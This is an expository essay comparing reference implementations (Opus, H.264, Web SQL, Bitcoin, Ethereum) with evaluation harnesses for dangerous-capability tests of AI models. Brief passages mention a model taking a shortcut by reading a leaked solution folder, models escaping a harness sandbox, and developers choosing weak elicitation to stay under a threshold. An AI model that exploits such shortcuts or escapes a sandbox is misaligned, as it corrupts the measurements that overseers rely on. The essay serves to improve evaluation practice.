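# Reference implementations as the standard of correctness for dangerous-capability tests of AI

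## What a reference implementation is and what an evaluation harness does

A reference implementation is a working program that accompanies a technical standard and shows what the standard requires. Programmers who write their own version compare it with the reference to find their mistakes. Many cryptographic algorithms and media formats have one, and so does the programming language Python. An evaluation harness is software that tests an AI model by giving it tasks, running it, scoring its output and computing a result. Companies and government institutes use harnesses to find out, among other things, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Two harnesses can give different results for the same model, and someone must then decide which to believe. One possible remedy is a reference harness, which is publicly released and which other evaluators treat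 as the standard for their own.

### Conformance

Much of the vocabulary for checking a program against a standard comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A specification is a set of requirements, and an implementation is whatever realises them. NIST's *What is this thing called Conformance?* counts documents and web pages as implementations, along with software. Conformance is the fulfilment of specified requirements, a definition NIST takes from an international guide to standards terms. *Conformance Testing*, a NIST text by Gray, Goldfine and colleagues, points out that there can be no conformance testing if a standard contains no criteria for conformance. For example, a tester cannot fail a program for being slow unless the standard has a requirement about speed.

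Testers generally cannot prove that a program meets a specification of any real size written in ordinary language, so they do something weaker, which Gray and colleagues call falsification testing. They feed the program a range of legal and illegal inputs and compare each output with the expected result. One wrong output shows that the program does not conform, while passing every test only gives some confidence that it does, and more if the inputs are numerous and varied. Programmers call a fixed input together with its required output a test vector. For a program that computes square roots, the input 9 with the output 3 is a test vector, and so is the input −1 with an error message, if the specification asks for one.

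The expected results have to come from somewhere, and this is one of the jobs of a reference implementation.

### Three roles for a reference implementation

Gray and colleagues define a reference implementation as an implementation that is "by definition conformant" to its standard. That phrase covers at least three arrangements, which differ in what happens when the program and the standard's text conflict.

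A reference implementation has the least authority when it only illustrates a standard. The standard's text is normative, meaning that it binds anyone who claims to follow the standard, and the program is informative. The program shows that the standard can be implemented and helps readers understand difficult passages. If the program and the text disagree, the program has a bug and its maintainers fix it.

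A reference implementation can also be the source of expected outputs. The people who write the conformance tests run it on chosen inputs and record the results. Officially, the text still ranks above the program. In practice, the burden of proof falls on a developer whose program fails a test, who must either change the program or persuade the committee that the recorded output is wrong. Gray and colleagues think a reference implementation is most useful early in a testing programme, when its developers can use it to try out the tests.

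Finally, the program can be the binding definition. *Executable Standards*, guidance from The Open Group, a consortium that publishes computing standards, permits a standard to consist of executable code, provided that members change the code only by consensus. Any written text might then be only supporting material. The consortium's example is a file format whose machine-readable schema files are themselves the standard. A program with this status cannot have a bug in the ordinary sense, because whatever it outputs is correct until the members agree to change the program.

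### Should a specification run?

Computer scientists argued around 1990 over whether code should serve as the definition of correct behaviour. They called such code an executable specification, because running it gives the required output for any input. *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable* (Hayes and Jones, 1989) warned against limiting specification languages to what a computer can execute. A reply, *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* (Fuchs, 1992), summarised the objections before answering them. According to that summary, a language that has to run can express less, and designers learn less from running individual test cases than from proving a general property. Programmers also tend to copy the specification's algorithm, even where another would serve better, and then have more trouble verifying a program that is built differently. Finally, a program produces one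 particular result where a looser specification would have allowed several.

That last complaint is the one that bears on standards, and sorting shows why. Suppose a specification for sorting records has two requirements: the output must contain exactly the records of the input, and their keys must never decrease. Take three records, each with a number as its key and a letter as its content: (2, b), (2, c), (1, a). Two outputs meet the specification:

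- (1, a), (2, b), (2, c)
- (1, a), (2, c), (2, b)

An insertion sort, which places records one at a time, keeps records with equal keys in their original order. Quicksort, a faster method, may reorder them. Suppose a committee publishes an insertion sort as its reference implementation and generates its test vectors from it. A quicksort that swaps two records with equal keys meets the written specification but fails the test, because the test requires an order that the committee never voted for.

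Fuchs replied that the fault lies in the choice of programming language. In a logic language one writes down a relation between input and output, and leaves the computer to search for outputs that satisfy it:

sort(X, Y) ← permutation(X, Y) ∧ ordered(Y)

In words, Y is a sorted version of X if Y is a rearrangement of X and is in order. The computer generates rearrangements and tests each one. Given the three records above, it returns both permitted answers, so the specification runs and still leaves the choice open. Fuchs also wanted specifications to be executable because no formal method can check them against what people informally had in mind, and people are more likely to notice a mistake in a specification if they can watch it run.

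The reply succeeds on its own example, but Fuchs conceded that such specifications usually run much less efficiently than ordinary implementations. In *Re: specifications*, a 1996 message in a discussion among compiler writers, Duff argued that if a programming language leaves the order of some operations open, a standard implementation would have to try every order and report every correct result, a "combinatorial explosion". Even twenty records with equal keys can be sorted into about 2.4 quintillion permitted orders. Later work was more hopeful that such specifications could be run at all, which *Agile Specifications* (2009) attributed to two decades of technical advances.

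Using the relation as a check takes less computation. The checker takes the input and another program's output, and tests whether the two requirements hold. This is quick however many permitted answers there are. The same method works for Hayes and Jones's square root specification, which accepts any result within 0.01 of the true root. A reference program that prints 1.4142 for the root of 2 doesn't show that 1.41 is also acceptable, but a checker with the tolerance written into it accepts both. So the objection applies most strongly to a reference that produces a single answer for other programs to match, and much less to one that checks their answers.

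Sorting also provides a real case of a program that became binding without anyone deciding that it should. The standard C library on most Linux systems has a sorting function called qsort. Neither the C standard nor POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, requires qsort to keep equal items in their original order, but for years the library's version usually did. Then its developers replaced the algorithm, which changed the order of equal items, and in January 2024 they put the old algorithm back. *stdlib* (Zanella, 2024), the note that accompanies the change, explains that multiple programs had come to expect the old order. It cites Hyrum's law, which holds that once a program has enough users, each of its observable behaviors will have somebody depending on it. (The restored function still switches to a method that does not keep the order when it cannot get enough memory, so these programs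 rely on something the library does not guarantee.) The same could happen to a harness that a laboratory published and labelled "informative".

### The five parts of an evaluation harness

Anthropic has published definitions for tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the performance, and a transcript is the complete record of a trial. A harness has five components: the task set, the prompts and scaffold, the sandbox, the scorer, and the aggregation of many trials into one score. Packages such as Inspect supply much of the code, but evaluators still have to make choices about every component.

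The task set is the collection of problems. In the invented task, a small company's web server has a file containing a random string of characters. The model has no password, but the task's designer planted a flaw in the login page, and a model that finds and exploits the flaw can read the file. The string is proof of success. Suppose the set has forty such tasks. If they are all too easy or all too hard, the set cannot distinguish between models. If the tasks were public when a model was trained, the model may have memorized the answers.

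The next components are the prompts and the scaffold, which is the program that lets a model act as an agent. The prompt gives the model the server's address and the goal. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a terminal, returns the output, and requests the next command until the model submits a string or reaches a limit, which the evaluator might set at 100 commands or 1,000. The evaluator also decides how much the model may reason before each step, what happens when the record of earlier steps grows too long for the model to read, and whether the developer's safeguards stay on. With safeguards on, the model may refuse to attack the server, and a simple scorer will record the refusal as a failure. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for adjusting all of this to get the best performance the model is capable of.

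The sandbox is the isolated set of machines on which the server and the terminal run. It protects the outside world from the model and determines which tools the model has and whether it can reach the internet. If the task's author accidentally leaves a copy of the solution in a folder, a model that reads it can get the string without attacking anything. Such shortcuts are common enough that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, searched its past transcripts for them. CAISI now suggests that evaluators standardise what agents may do in each benchmark.

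The invented task is about as easy to score as a task can be, because the scorer only compares the submitted string with the planted one. Even so, somebody must decide whether a stray quotation mark makes the answer wrong, whether a string counts if the model printed it but never submitted it, and how to score the model that read the forgotten folder. Most tasks are harder to score. For example, Anthropic describes an agent that failed an evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user.

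Aggregation turns the trials into a single number, and different aggregation rules can give very different numbers for the same model and transcripts. Suppose the model has a 0.3 chance of success at each attempt on each of the forty tasks, independently, and the evaluator runs five attempts per task. The average success rate will be near 30%. If a task counts as solved when at least one of the five attempts succeeds, a measure known as pass@5, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If most of the five attempts must succeed, the expected score is about 16%.

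The fullest official answer so far on how much of a test setup evaluators should share comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government bodies with ten members. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that scoring always be comparable, with the same criteria and the same graders. Prompts and settings can differ, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are poor evidence of what that model could do with a good one. The guidance is mainly for tests that a model answers in text. Agents are outside its formal scope, though the network adds that the practices carry over to many agent tests.

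The advice rests on the same concern as the dispute over sorting. A standard scaffold would make one way of eliciting performance compulsory, just as the committee's insertion sort made one order of records compulsory. The effect would be worse, because a scaffold that is a poor fit for a model understates what the model can do, whereas the order that the committee's sort ruled out was at least as good as the one it required. A standard scorer carries less of this risk because it judges answers that other people's set-ups have produced.

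When a laboratory compares its harness with a reference, the implementation under test is the laboratory's harness, and the AI model is part of the input. The laboratory can run both harnesses on one model and compare the scores. But model outputs vary from run to run, and NAAIMES warns that they do so even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. A gap between the two scores may therefore come from chance or from any of the five components. The laboratory can also feed the same stored transcript to both scorers and compare the verdicts. A stored transcript with an agreed verdict is a test vector in the old sense, at least when the scorer is ordinary code. If another language model does the grading, its verdicts can vary too.

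### Why disagreement matters more at a threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists assessing models for dual-use cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, as one of CAISI's duties. Some of these tests use agents because finding a security flaw takes many steps. CAISI gives finding software vulnerabilities as a typical agent task.

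People use these tests to make decisions. A company's policy may require stronger safeguards before it releases a model that reaches a certain level of capability, or may rule out release. A government may impose its own duties at such a level. Because these decisions depend on a threshold, a difference in scores that would be minor in a research paper can change the outcome. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards once a model solves half of the forty invented tasks. An evaluator who reports the average, 30%, clears the model, while one who reports pass@5, 83%, does not. Both calculations are correct, and the policy doesn't specify which to use. Using the average could put a dangerous model on the market with only ordinary safeguards, while using pass@5 could delay a harmless one. A developer who chooses its own harness could also stay below the threshold through settings that are each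 defensible on their own.

Regulators have begun to ask for results that others can reproduce. NAAIMES notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as internal and external validity. But CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from January 2026, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". For now, NAAIMES advises evaluators to check that their early results roughly match the scores that developers or others have published, and to investigate large gaps. This check already treats somebody else's harness as the standard, though nobody has established that the published score was correct.

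A reference harness would make the standard of correctness explicit. It differs from a reference model, which is a fixed AI model with known scores. A laboratory runs a reference model through its own harness to check that it gets the expected scores, much as a shopkeeper tests a scale with a known weight. People who discuss a "public reference model" usually mean the harness. The question is whether a public reference harness could settle which evaluators are right about dangerous capabilities. If it could, it also matters which of its five components could do this, and whether they would serve as an illustration, a source of expected outputs or the binding definition.

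## Opus and video codecs, where program code is the standard

Opus is a format for compressing sound, intended for internet calls, video meetings, game chat and live music. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the Opus standard in September 2012. Unlike most IETF standards, which define a format in English, it defines the format with a program in the language C, and the program takes precedence if the English description disagrees with it. The program has this precedence only for decoding, which turns a compressed file back into sound. Developers can do the encoding in any way that produces a valid file. AI evaluators could similarly all use the same scorer but choose their own prompts and scaffolds.

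### Encoders and decoders

An encoder compresses a recording into a stream of bits. A microphone that records a voice at 48,000 samples per second, with 16 bits per sample, produces 768,000 bits per second. Opus can carry such speech well with about 32,000. The encoder typically cuts the recording into frames of 20 milliseconds, so at this rate it has 640 bits to describe the 960 samples in each frame. It has to discard much of the detail, and the skill in writing an encoder lies in choosing what listeners will miss least. For example, the encoder published with the standard gives extra bits to a band of frequencies that is much louder than its neighbours.

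An encoder can choose among many streams to represent the same recording, some better than others, but a decoder turns each stream into one sequence of sound samples, apart from rounding differences.

### Code as the definition

Valin, Vos and Terriberry (2012) explain in *Definition of the Opus Audio Codec* why they made the code normative. Every implementer has to reproduce the decoder's extensive integer arithmetic exactly, including the rounding, and English is too ambiguous to specify it, so the standard needed a symbolic language. Publishing both formulas and a program would have created two exact definitions and required a rule for conflicts between them. They decided that the program should prevail, for compatibility and testing, so they left out the separate formulas and used C as the only exact notation. The English text explains what the decoder does and why. The source code takes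 up about 157 pages of the standard, packed into a text encoding that readers have to unpack with a short command.

Only the decoder part of this code is normative, although the encoder shares much of it. The developers maintain a newer version in a public repository, but the code printed in the standard remains binding.

In 2016 Rostislav Pehlivanov reported a wrong equation in the written description of the Opus encoder. He found it by comparing the equation with its counterpart for the decoder and with the reference implementation, and the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* lists the error as verified. Opus packs symbols into bits by repeatedly narrowing a range of numbers, and each symbol should narrow the range to its own share. For a symbol assigned the first 30% of the range, the correct equation leaves that 30%, while the published equation left 70%. An encoder built from the published equation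 would have produced streams that decoders misread.

### Testing a decoder

A developer who has written a new Opus decoder tests it in three steps:

1. The developer runs the decoder on twelve compressed files, the test vectors, at every sampling rate and number of channels that it supports. A decoder with all five rates in both mono and stereo needs 120 runs.
2. The test program checks the state of the range decoder, the component that unpacks bits into symbols. This state is a number that changes with every symbol, so a decoder that misreads one will normally end up with the wrong number. The match must be exact.
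3. A tool called opus_compare measures how far the sound samples are from the reference decoder's output, and the difference must stay within a tolerance.

The tool reports quality on a scale where 100 means identical output and 0 is the lowest passing mark. Valin and colleagues set the zero point to match white noise 48 decibels below the signal, about the quality of a cassette deck. The noise then has about one 250th of the signal's amplitude. They recommend a score above 90 when the decoder produces 48,000 samples per second. At lower rates even a good decoder may score only 50, because converting the sampling rate causes harmless timing differences. A decoder with a low score can still sound very good, but the developer should confirm that with listening tests.

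The IETF planned for a tolerance from the start. *Guidelines for Development of an Audio Codec within the IETF* (Valin, Borilin and colleagues, 2012) advised against requiring identical output because that could favour certain types of processor. Every decoder would have had to reproduce one processor's rounding. Even the reference implementation comes in two versions, one for processors that handle fractions directly and one that uses only integers. *opus-decoder 0.1.1* (Docs.rs), a decoder written in Rust, copies the comparison tool's method for the same reason and notes that small differences between platforms are acceptable.

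The test therefore allows no misread symbols but accepts small errors in samples, since a sample can be slightly off without anyone hearing it. This tolerance covers differences in arithmetic between programs that should produce nearly the same output on every run. Results that vary by chance need a different kind of tolerance, as in the MLPerf benchmarks.

The Opus test vectors are designed to exercise every part of the decoder, so they sound considerably worse than ordinary Opus audio. Normal recordings might never have reached the rarely used branches of the code, where mistakes can go unnoticed for years.

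### Correcting the normative code

Before publishing the Opus standard, its authors fed the decoder random and corrupted packets while a debugging tool checked for memory errors. The tool reported none. Five years later, *Updates to the Opus Audio Codec* (Valin and Vos, 2017) listed eight problems. It fixed seven by changing lines of the C code and the eighth by giving decoders a new option, without changing the English text.

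Two of the changes closed security flaws. In one, a packet's stated padding could exceed 2³¹ − 1 bytes, the most the program's counter could hold. The decoder might then read up to about 60 kilobytes of memory past the end of the packet. The danger was limited, since the packet had to be larger than about 16 megabytes, and the authors tried and failed to crash a real application this way. The flaw's number in the public register of vulnerabilities dates from 2013, so the official definition of Opus contained a known security flaw for roughly four years.

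Testers also found streams that made the decoder's integers overflow 32 bits. The C standard does not define the result of such an overflow, so two compilers could turn the same normative code into decoders that behave differently. The normative code therefore did not determine the correct output for those streams.

Formally, any other output of the old code was correct until the IETF changed the code. In practice, the engineers easily recognised mistakes because they had criteria that did not come from the code. For instance, a decoder should not read other programs' data or its own stray memory, and it should not add a click when the sound switches modes. Maintainers of a reference harness would also need such criteria to tell when to correct it.

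All but two of the corrections were too small to affect the conformance test. One of the two improved the sound of certain low-bitrate streams, where the old decoder sometimes filled a frequency band with white noise. The other was the new option, which lets a decoder skip a phase shift that can cancel out part of the sound when someone mixes stereo down to mono. A decoder with either change could fail the old test, so Valin and Vos published new expected outputs for the same twelve compressed files, one set with the phase shift and one without. They recommend the new outputs for newer decoders, but a decoder complies if it passes the old test or either version of the new one, so two compliant decoders can now differ by more than the original tolerance allowed.

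### Video standards put the text first

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and two other standards bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish a series of video formats that includes H.264 and its successors, HEVC and VVC. Each format has reference software, but that software has a lower status than the Opus decoder. For H.264, ITU (2016) specifies that nobody has to use the software to make a conforming encoder or decoder, and that the standard's requirements "take precedence over the behaviour of the reference software". The same two rules appear for HEVC in ISO/IEC's *High efficiency coding and media delivery in heterogeneous environments* (2017) and for VVC in ISO/IEC's *Reference software for versatile video coding* (2022). ITU nonetheless describes the H.264 software as an integral part of H.264.2, a separate standard whose purpose is to publish it.

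ISO/IEC's *Advanced Video Coding conformance* (2005) sets out the roles of the written standard, the software and the test files for H.264. The written standard defines the value of every sample in every decoded picture. Anyone who claims that a stream conforms must run it through the reference decoder software, which must report no errors. Passing gives "only a strong presumption" that the stream conforms, because the software does not check every requirement, and further tests may be necessary.

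The test files are for decoders. Each contains a valid stream, usually with the correct pictures or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from those pictures). A conforming decoder has to reproduce the sample values exactly. If a file has neither the pictures nor a hash, the tester compares the decoder's output with the reference decoder's. The reference software therefore sometimes supplies the expected answers, even though the text of the standard takes precedence over it, and a developer who disputed such an answer would have to argue from the text.

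Bugs are simpler to fix under this arrangement. A 2005 correction to H.264's reference software fixed various minor errors in the decoder and changed only the C source code (ITU, 2005). The definition of H.264 stayed the same, whereas the Opus engineers had to amend the definition of Opus to repair their decoder.

Opus makes its program binding but accepts output that is only close to the program's. H.264 is stricter, allowing no difference in output, even though its text takes precedence over its program. The designers of a reference harness would likewise have to decide separately which document or program settles disputes and how closely other harnesses must agree with it.

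### What a free encoder made possible

Neither Opus nor H.264 prescribes how to encode. An H.264 encoder conforms if the streams it produces conform. For Opus, Valin and colleagues advised in the project guidelines that the standard should contain only the binding rules needed for different products to work together. They thought that in practice this meant standardizing only the decoder, "so that the encoder can improve over time". Developers could also choose their own balance between sound quality and computing effort.

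This works because an Opus stream contains all the information about the encoder's choices that the decoder needs. A developer can invent a better way to allocate bits, and phones that already have an Opus decoder will play the result without an update. If the standard had also fixed the encoder, a better method would have required a new standard. For one of the encoder's searches, the Opus standard describes the reference encoder's method as a good compromise between quality and computation, but explicitly permits any other method.

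In 2009, six years after H.264 first appeared, ITU incorporated changes to the format's reference software that included better compression by the encoder, and the streams still had to conform to the same standard. Different encoders for a single format can also compete. Opus' *Codec Landscape* reports a listening test of music at 64,000 bits per second in which Opus did better than two rival encoders for an older format, HE-AAC. Both HE-AAC encoders produced files for the same kind of decoder, so listeners could compare how well their developers had done. The Opus developers hoped that newer encoders would surpass the quality measured in such tests.

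This freedom is limited because an encoder must never produce an invalid stream, and the decoder's design rules out some improvements. For example, one layer of Opus has to look 2.5 milliseconds ahead in the recording. No encoder can shorten that delay, because it depends on how much the frames overlap, which the decoder determines.

Developers who are free to design their own encoders can produce bad ones. The guidelines therefore suggested a minimum quality below which the IETF would advise against using an encoder, such as a score about 0.1 points below the reference encoder's on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality. The reference encoder would then serve as a quality benchmark, and developers would not have to copy its method.

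### A fixed scorer and free elicitation

In an AI evaluation, the scorer would correspond to the decoder and elicitation to the encoder. Evaluators could use whatever prompts and scaffolds they liked, and one published scorer would judge the resulting transcripts. NAAIMES similarly advises keeping scoring comparable while allowing prompts to differ, and government institutes have made a similar distinction between generating outputs and scoring them.

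The comparison holds well for a scorer made of ordinary code. The maintainers of a reference scorer could publish transcripts with the required verdicts, choosing awkward cases over typical ones, as was done for Opus. For the invented web server task, these would include the stray quotation mark and the forgotten folder. Another laboratory's scorer should match every verdict exactly, since pass/fail verdicts have no rounding error. An evaluator with a better scaffold might later get more successes from the same model, and the scorer would count them by the same rules.

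For this to work, the transcript would have to be as complete as an Opus stream. The submitted string alone does not show whether the model broke in through the login page or opened the forgotten folder. The maintainers would first have to standardise what a transcript records, including the model's commands and the files it could access. That choice would restrict elicitation, as the Opus decoder restricts encoders. For example, a scorer that could read only terminal commands could not score an agent that attacked the server by clicking through a web browser.

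Corrections to a scorer would be harder to handle than corrections to Opus were. The IETF could let both old and new decoders comply because they play the same streams with small differences in sound. A corrected scoring rule, however, can turn a failure into a success. In a set of forty tasks, each reversed verdict changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, which could move a model across a threshold. A safety policy based on such a score would have to name the version of the scorer it uses.

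The comparison with codecs fails for elicitation, because testers have no equivalent reference to check their results against. Anyone who doubts an Opus decoder can run the reference decoder on the same stream and compare the outputs. Encoder developers can compare their results with the original recording. In one of the listening tests that Hoene et al. (2013) describe, 17 people rated compressed speech, and the testers had the uncompressed recordings as a reference, so they could tell how much quality each encoder had lost.

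An evaluator has no equivalent of the original recording. If a model completes 30% of the tasks with a given scaffold, its true capability might be 35% or 90%. A success without cheating proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may be due to the model or the scaffold. Chance aside, the best score anyone has obtained is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. A reference scorer can show whether an evaluator counted the successes correctly, but not how many more a better scaffold would have produced.

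The incentives also differ. Competition tends to improve encoders, because a company that sells a poor one risks losing customers. But a company that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities may prefer a low score, and if it is free to choose its elicitation methods, it can choose weak ones.

A minimum standard like the one the IETF guidelines suggested for encoder quality could be part of a remedy. The maintainers of a reference harness could publish a scaffold along with the scorer and require an evaluator's own scaffold to perform about as well or better on the same model. Evaluators could still use better methods, and applying the rule wouldn't require knowing the model's true capability. But if the published scaffold suited a new model badly, a company could meet the requirement and still miss most of what its model can do.

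## Web SQL, Bitcoin and Ethereum: one implementation or several

Opus entered the IETF's standards process at the first level, Proposed Standard, where a specification usually needs no working program behind it. To reach the top level, Internet Standard, it needs at least two implementations that work together, each written from the specification without copying the other's code. The IETF therefore uses a second program to find faults in a standard, whereas a reference harness would be a single program used to find faults in other people's programs.

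### The two-implementation rule

Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*, required the two implementations to come from "different code bases" and applied the rule to every option and feature. Any feature that two such implementations did not share had to be removed before the standard could advance. Dusseault and Sparks (2009), in *Guidance on Interoperation and Implementation Reports for Advancement to Draft Standard*, give an example from RTP, a protocol for live sound and video. Testers knew of no program that used one method of sending RTP over TCP, the internet's usual protocol for reliable delivery, so that method was removed from the specification.

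The rule mainly detects gaps in the specification. Suppose a protocol starts each message with a number giving its length, and the specification doesn't state whether the length includes that number. A team that writes both the sender and the receiver will make the same choice in each, so the two will work together. A second team, working only from the specification, may choose differently. If it does, the first message between the two teams' programs will fail, and the committee will learn that its specification is incomplete.

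This works only if the second team has nothing but the text. Dusseault and Sparks want different people at different organisations to write the programs, using different code and protocol libraries. They allow a looser definition if there is evidence that the programs work together because of the protocol's quality and not because of "out-of-band understandings or common code". If a protocol is not yet in use and has only two implementations, the report on them should give their "genealogy", meaning the libraries they use and the code they are based on, and should mention whether the programmers needed a lot of help from the mailing list.

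In 2011 the IETF relaxed the procedure. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) merged the top two levels and dropped the formal interoperability report, since widespread use already shows that programs work together. It kept the requirement of two independent implementations and added that the specification must have no known errors that would stop a new program from working with existing ones. According to the document, the vast majority of standards never advance beyond the first level, so most have never had to meet the rule. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a May 2026 draft that would replace both documents, keeps the requirement of two implementations.

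### Web SQL and its single database

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, stopped work on the Web SQL Database specification because it could not find a second implementation. The specification would have let a web page store data in a database inside the browser and search it with SQL, the usual database language. Every interested browser maker built it on SQLite, a free database program. Hickson (2010) gives this as the reason for the impasse in *Web SQL Database*, the final version of the specification.

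The document specifies how a page opens a database, in what order the browser runs the page's commands, and which error codes it returns. Its only sentence on the SQL language itself requires browsers to implement "the SQL dialect supported by Sqlite 3.6.19". Database programs differ in the SQL they accept, so anyone writing a second implementation would have had to work out the rules from SQLite's behaviour, including any accidental behaviour. The editor, Ian Hickson, recalled that he had offered several times to write the rules down, but nobody wanted to build a second implementation from them (Hickson 2011). In the comments on Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5* (2010), Arun Ranganathan of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, wrote that "do what SQLite does" was not a good standard.

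Some web developers thought the W3C had made a mistake. Maynard (2011) called the decision "a catastrophic failure of the W3C process" because it seemed to penalise SQLite for being too good. In the same discussion, Aryeh Gregor argued more carefully that people want two implementations for practical reasons, such as competition and freedom from lock-in, and that an open reference implementation already provides much of this. SQLite is in the public domain and runs on every major operating system, so no company could use it to control the web. Gregor conceded that a single implementation "stifles innovation" in the long term. Supporters of a public reference harness could make the same argument, because a harness that anyone can read and copy gives its maintainers less power than a secret one.

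Jonas Sicking, a Mozilla developer, replied to Gregor that browser makers have to keep installing new versions of SQLite to get critical fixes, but its developers do not promise that a new version will treat every SQL statement as the old one did (Sicking, 2011). The owner of an ordinary program can test it before upgrading SQLite, but the author of a web page cannot, because visitors update their browsers whenever they like. Sicking also did not want to be tied to SQLite if a better database appeared, and noted that some companies refused to include SQLite for legal reasons.

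Security fixes cause the problem that is hardest to avoid. Greef (2011) quotes a message in which Tab Atkins goes through browser makers' options after someone finds a security bug in SQLite. They can move to a newer version that already has the fix, patch SQLite themselves and upgrade to the patched version, or fix only their own separate copy. Any of these may break existing websites, but staying on the old version leaves users exposed.

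Chrome ran into this conflict during the years it kept Web SQL. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL* explains that SQLite's designers had not originally meant it to run malicious commands, but Web SQL let any web page send them. Chrome therefore needed SQLite's updates, while the specification required the exact behaviour of version 3.6.19. Firefox never had Web SQL, Safari's developers removed it in 2019, and Chrome's developers removed it in version 119 of Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is built.

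A reference harness could put evaluators in the same position. Suppose a safety policy sets its threshold at half of the forty invented tasks, as measured by version 1.0 of the harness, and someone discovers that models can escape from its sandbox. Responsible evaluators would stop using version 1.0, but the repair might disable a tool that models relied on, and scores might fall. As with Opus, the maintainers would need criteria from outside the code to tell whether the repair had gone too far. Here, those criteria would be a list of what the sandbox must allow and block.

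### Bitcoin's unwritten rule

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose record of payments is copied across many computers called nodes. Participants called miners collect payments into blocks and add them to a chain, and each node checks a new block before accepting it. When there are competing chains, a node follows the valid one that took the most computing work. If some nodes reject a block that others accept, the record can split in two, and a dishonest customer may be able to spend the same coins once on each chain.

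Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, warned in 2010 that "a second implementation would be a menace to the network" because all nodes must get identical results (quoted in crypto.news' *Bcoin*, 2017). Yet in March 2013 the network split between two versions of the same program.

*March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013) traces the split to the database in which nodes kept their records. Versions before 0.8 used Berkeley DB, which locks each page of a file that it is working on. The maximum number of locks has to be set in advance, and Bitcoin's developers had set it too low. They had not noticed because blocks of the maximum size had gone through on the test network without trouble, and no one had realized that a smaller block could need more locks. Version 0.8 used LevelDB, which had no such limit.

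On 11 March a miner produced a block that drew on more earlier payments than any block before it. Nodes with version 0.8 accepted the block, while some older nodes ran out of locks and rejected it. Miners with about 60% of the network's computing power were extending the new chain, so the older nodes' chain could not catch up by itself. The operators of two large groups of miners, BTC Guild and Slush, went back to version 0.7, although this cost them a lot of money. Their switch put most of the computing power behind the old chain, which eventually overtook the new one, and the 0.8 nodes switched to it. The split had lasted 24 blocks, or about six hours, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013). At least one person spent a large sum twice, apparently as an experiment.

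Andresen concluded that the lock limit "implicitly had become a network consensus rule". Nobody had written the rule down, and the developers of version 0.8 removed it without knowing it existed. During the emergency, one developer proposed that miners should upgrade first if a new version rejects more blocks, and last if it rejects fewer. Maxwell (2013), in *Warning*, asked in reply what to do "if you aren't aware that you're making a change". A year earlier, the bug report *Large blockchain re-orgs can fail* (2012) had described the same database running out of locks when a node had to switch from one long chain to another. It suggested letting affected users raise the limit.

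The developers first repaired the program by making the mistake an explicit rule. *Fixes for 0.8.1 release* (2013) made nodes reject blocks that would need more than about 10,000 locks, but only until 15 May, to give people time to upgrade or raise the limit. In August the network accepted a block that unpatched nodes could not process, and those nodes dropped off the main chain.

Even if everyone had agreed to use the old program, it would have been a poor definition of a valid block, because two nodes running the same version, 0.7.2, could disagree about a block. The number of locks a block needed depended on how each node's database file was arranged on disk. Similarly, two compilers could turn the original Opus code into decoders that behaved differently.

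A harness contains many numbers that somebody had to choose. Suppose a reference harness shows a model only the first 10,000 characters of a command's output. This makes no difference for years, until a new model tries to find the flaw in the web server by printing and reading all of the server's code at once, and fails because most of the code is missing. Every laboratory that uses the reference harness gets the same low score, which looks like confirmation. A laboratory whose own harness has no such limit gets a higher score, which counts as wrong if the reference defines what is correct.

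Bitcoin's operators had good reason to go back to the chain that followed the faulty rule, because a payment network needs its nodes to agree on one record, and it matters less which of two reasonable records they choose. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities, however, are trying to find out what a model can do, and agreeing on a score that is too low doesn't make the model less dangerous.

### Ethereum's specification and its clients

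Ethereum, another blockchain network, also runs small programs called contracts. Each of its nodes runs one of at least half a dozen independent programs, called clients, such as Geth and Nethermind. The Ethereum Foundation's *Specifications* explains that having several clients limits the damage from a flaw in any one of them and prevents a single team from controlling the network. But the clients must agree on every result to the last byte, or the chain splits as Bitcoin's did.

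For most of Ethereum's history, client developers worked from the Yellow Paper, a dense mathematical document, along with individual proposals for changes and the behaviour of existing clients. They now also have a reference implementation in Python, the Ethereum Execution Layer Specifications (EELS). Its maintainers want it to be easy to read and accept that it is slow. They repeat code on purpose so that a reader can follow the processing of a block from top to bottom in one place. For each major upgrade of the network, they copy the whole specification and edit the copy. This keeps the old rules available as a working program, but a correction that affects every upgrade has to go into every copy.

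The maintainers use the Python program to produce expected results for the clients. Ethereum Foundation's *State Transition Tests* builds a simple test, which reaches a client as follows:

1. The test's author describes a starting state in Python. It contains an account with some money and a contract with four instructions, which store the number 3 in slot 0 of the contract's memory and then stop. The author adds a transaction that calls the contract, and states the expected result, which is that slot 0 contains 3.
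2. A command called "fill" runs the transaction through EELS and checks that slot 0 does contain 3. It also computes the complete state of the accounts after the transaction. It saves the starting state, the transaction and the final state in a file called a fixture, which is a test vector.
3. A client reads the fixture, sets up the same starting state and runs the transaction with its own code. It passes if it arrives at the same final state.
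4. If a client fails, the maintainers help its developers find the cause, and they use what they learn to correct the specification and the tests.

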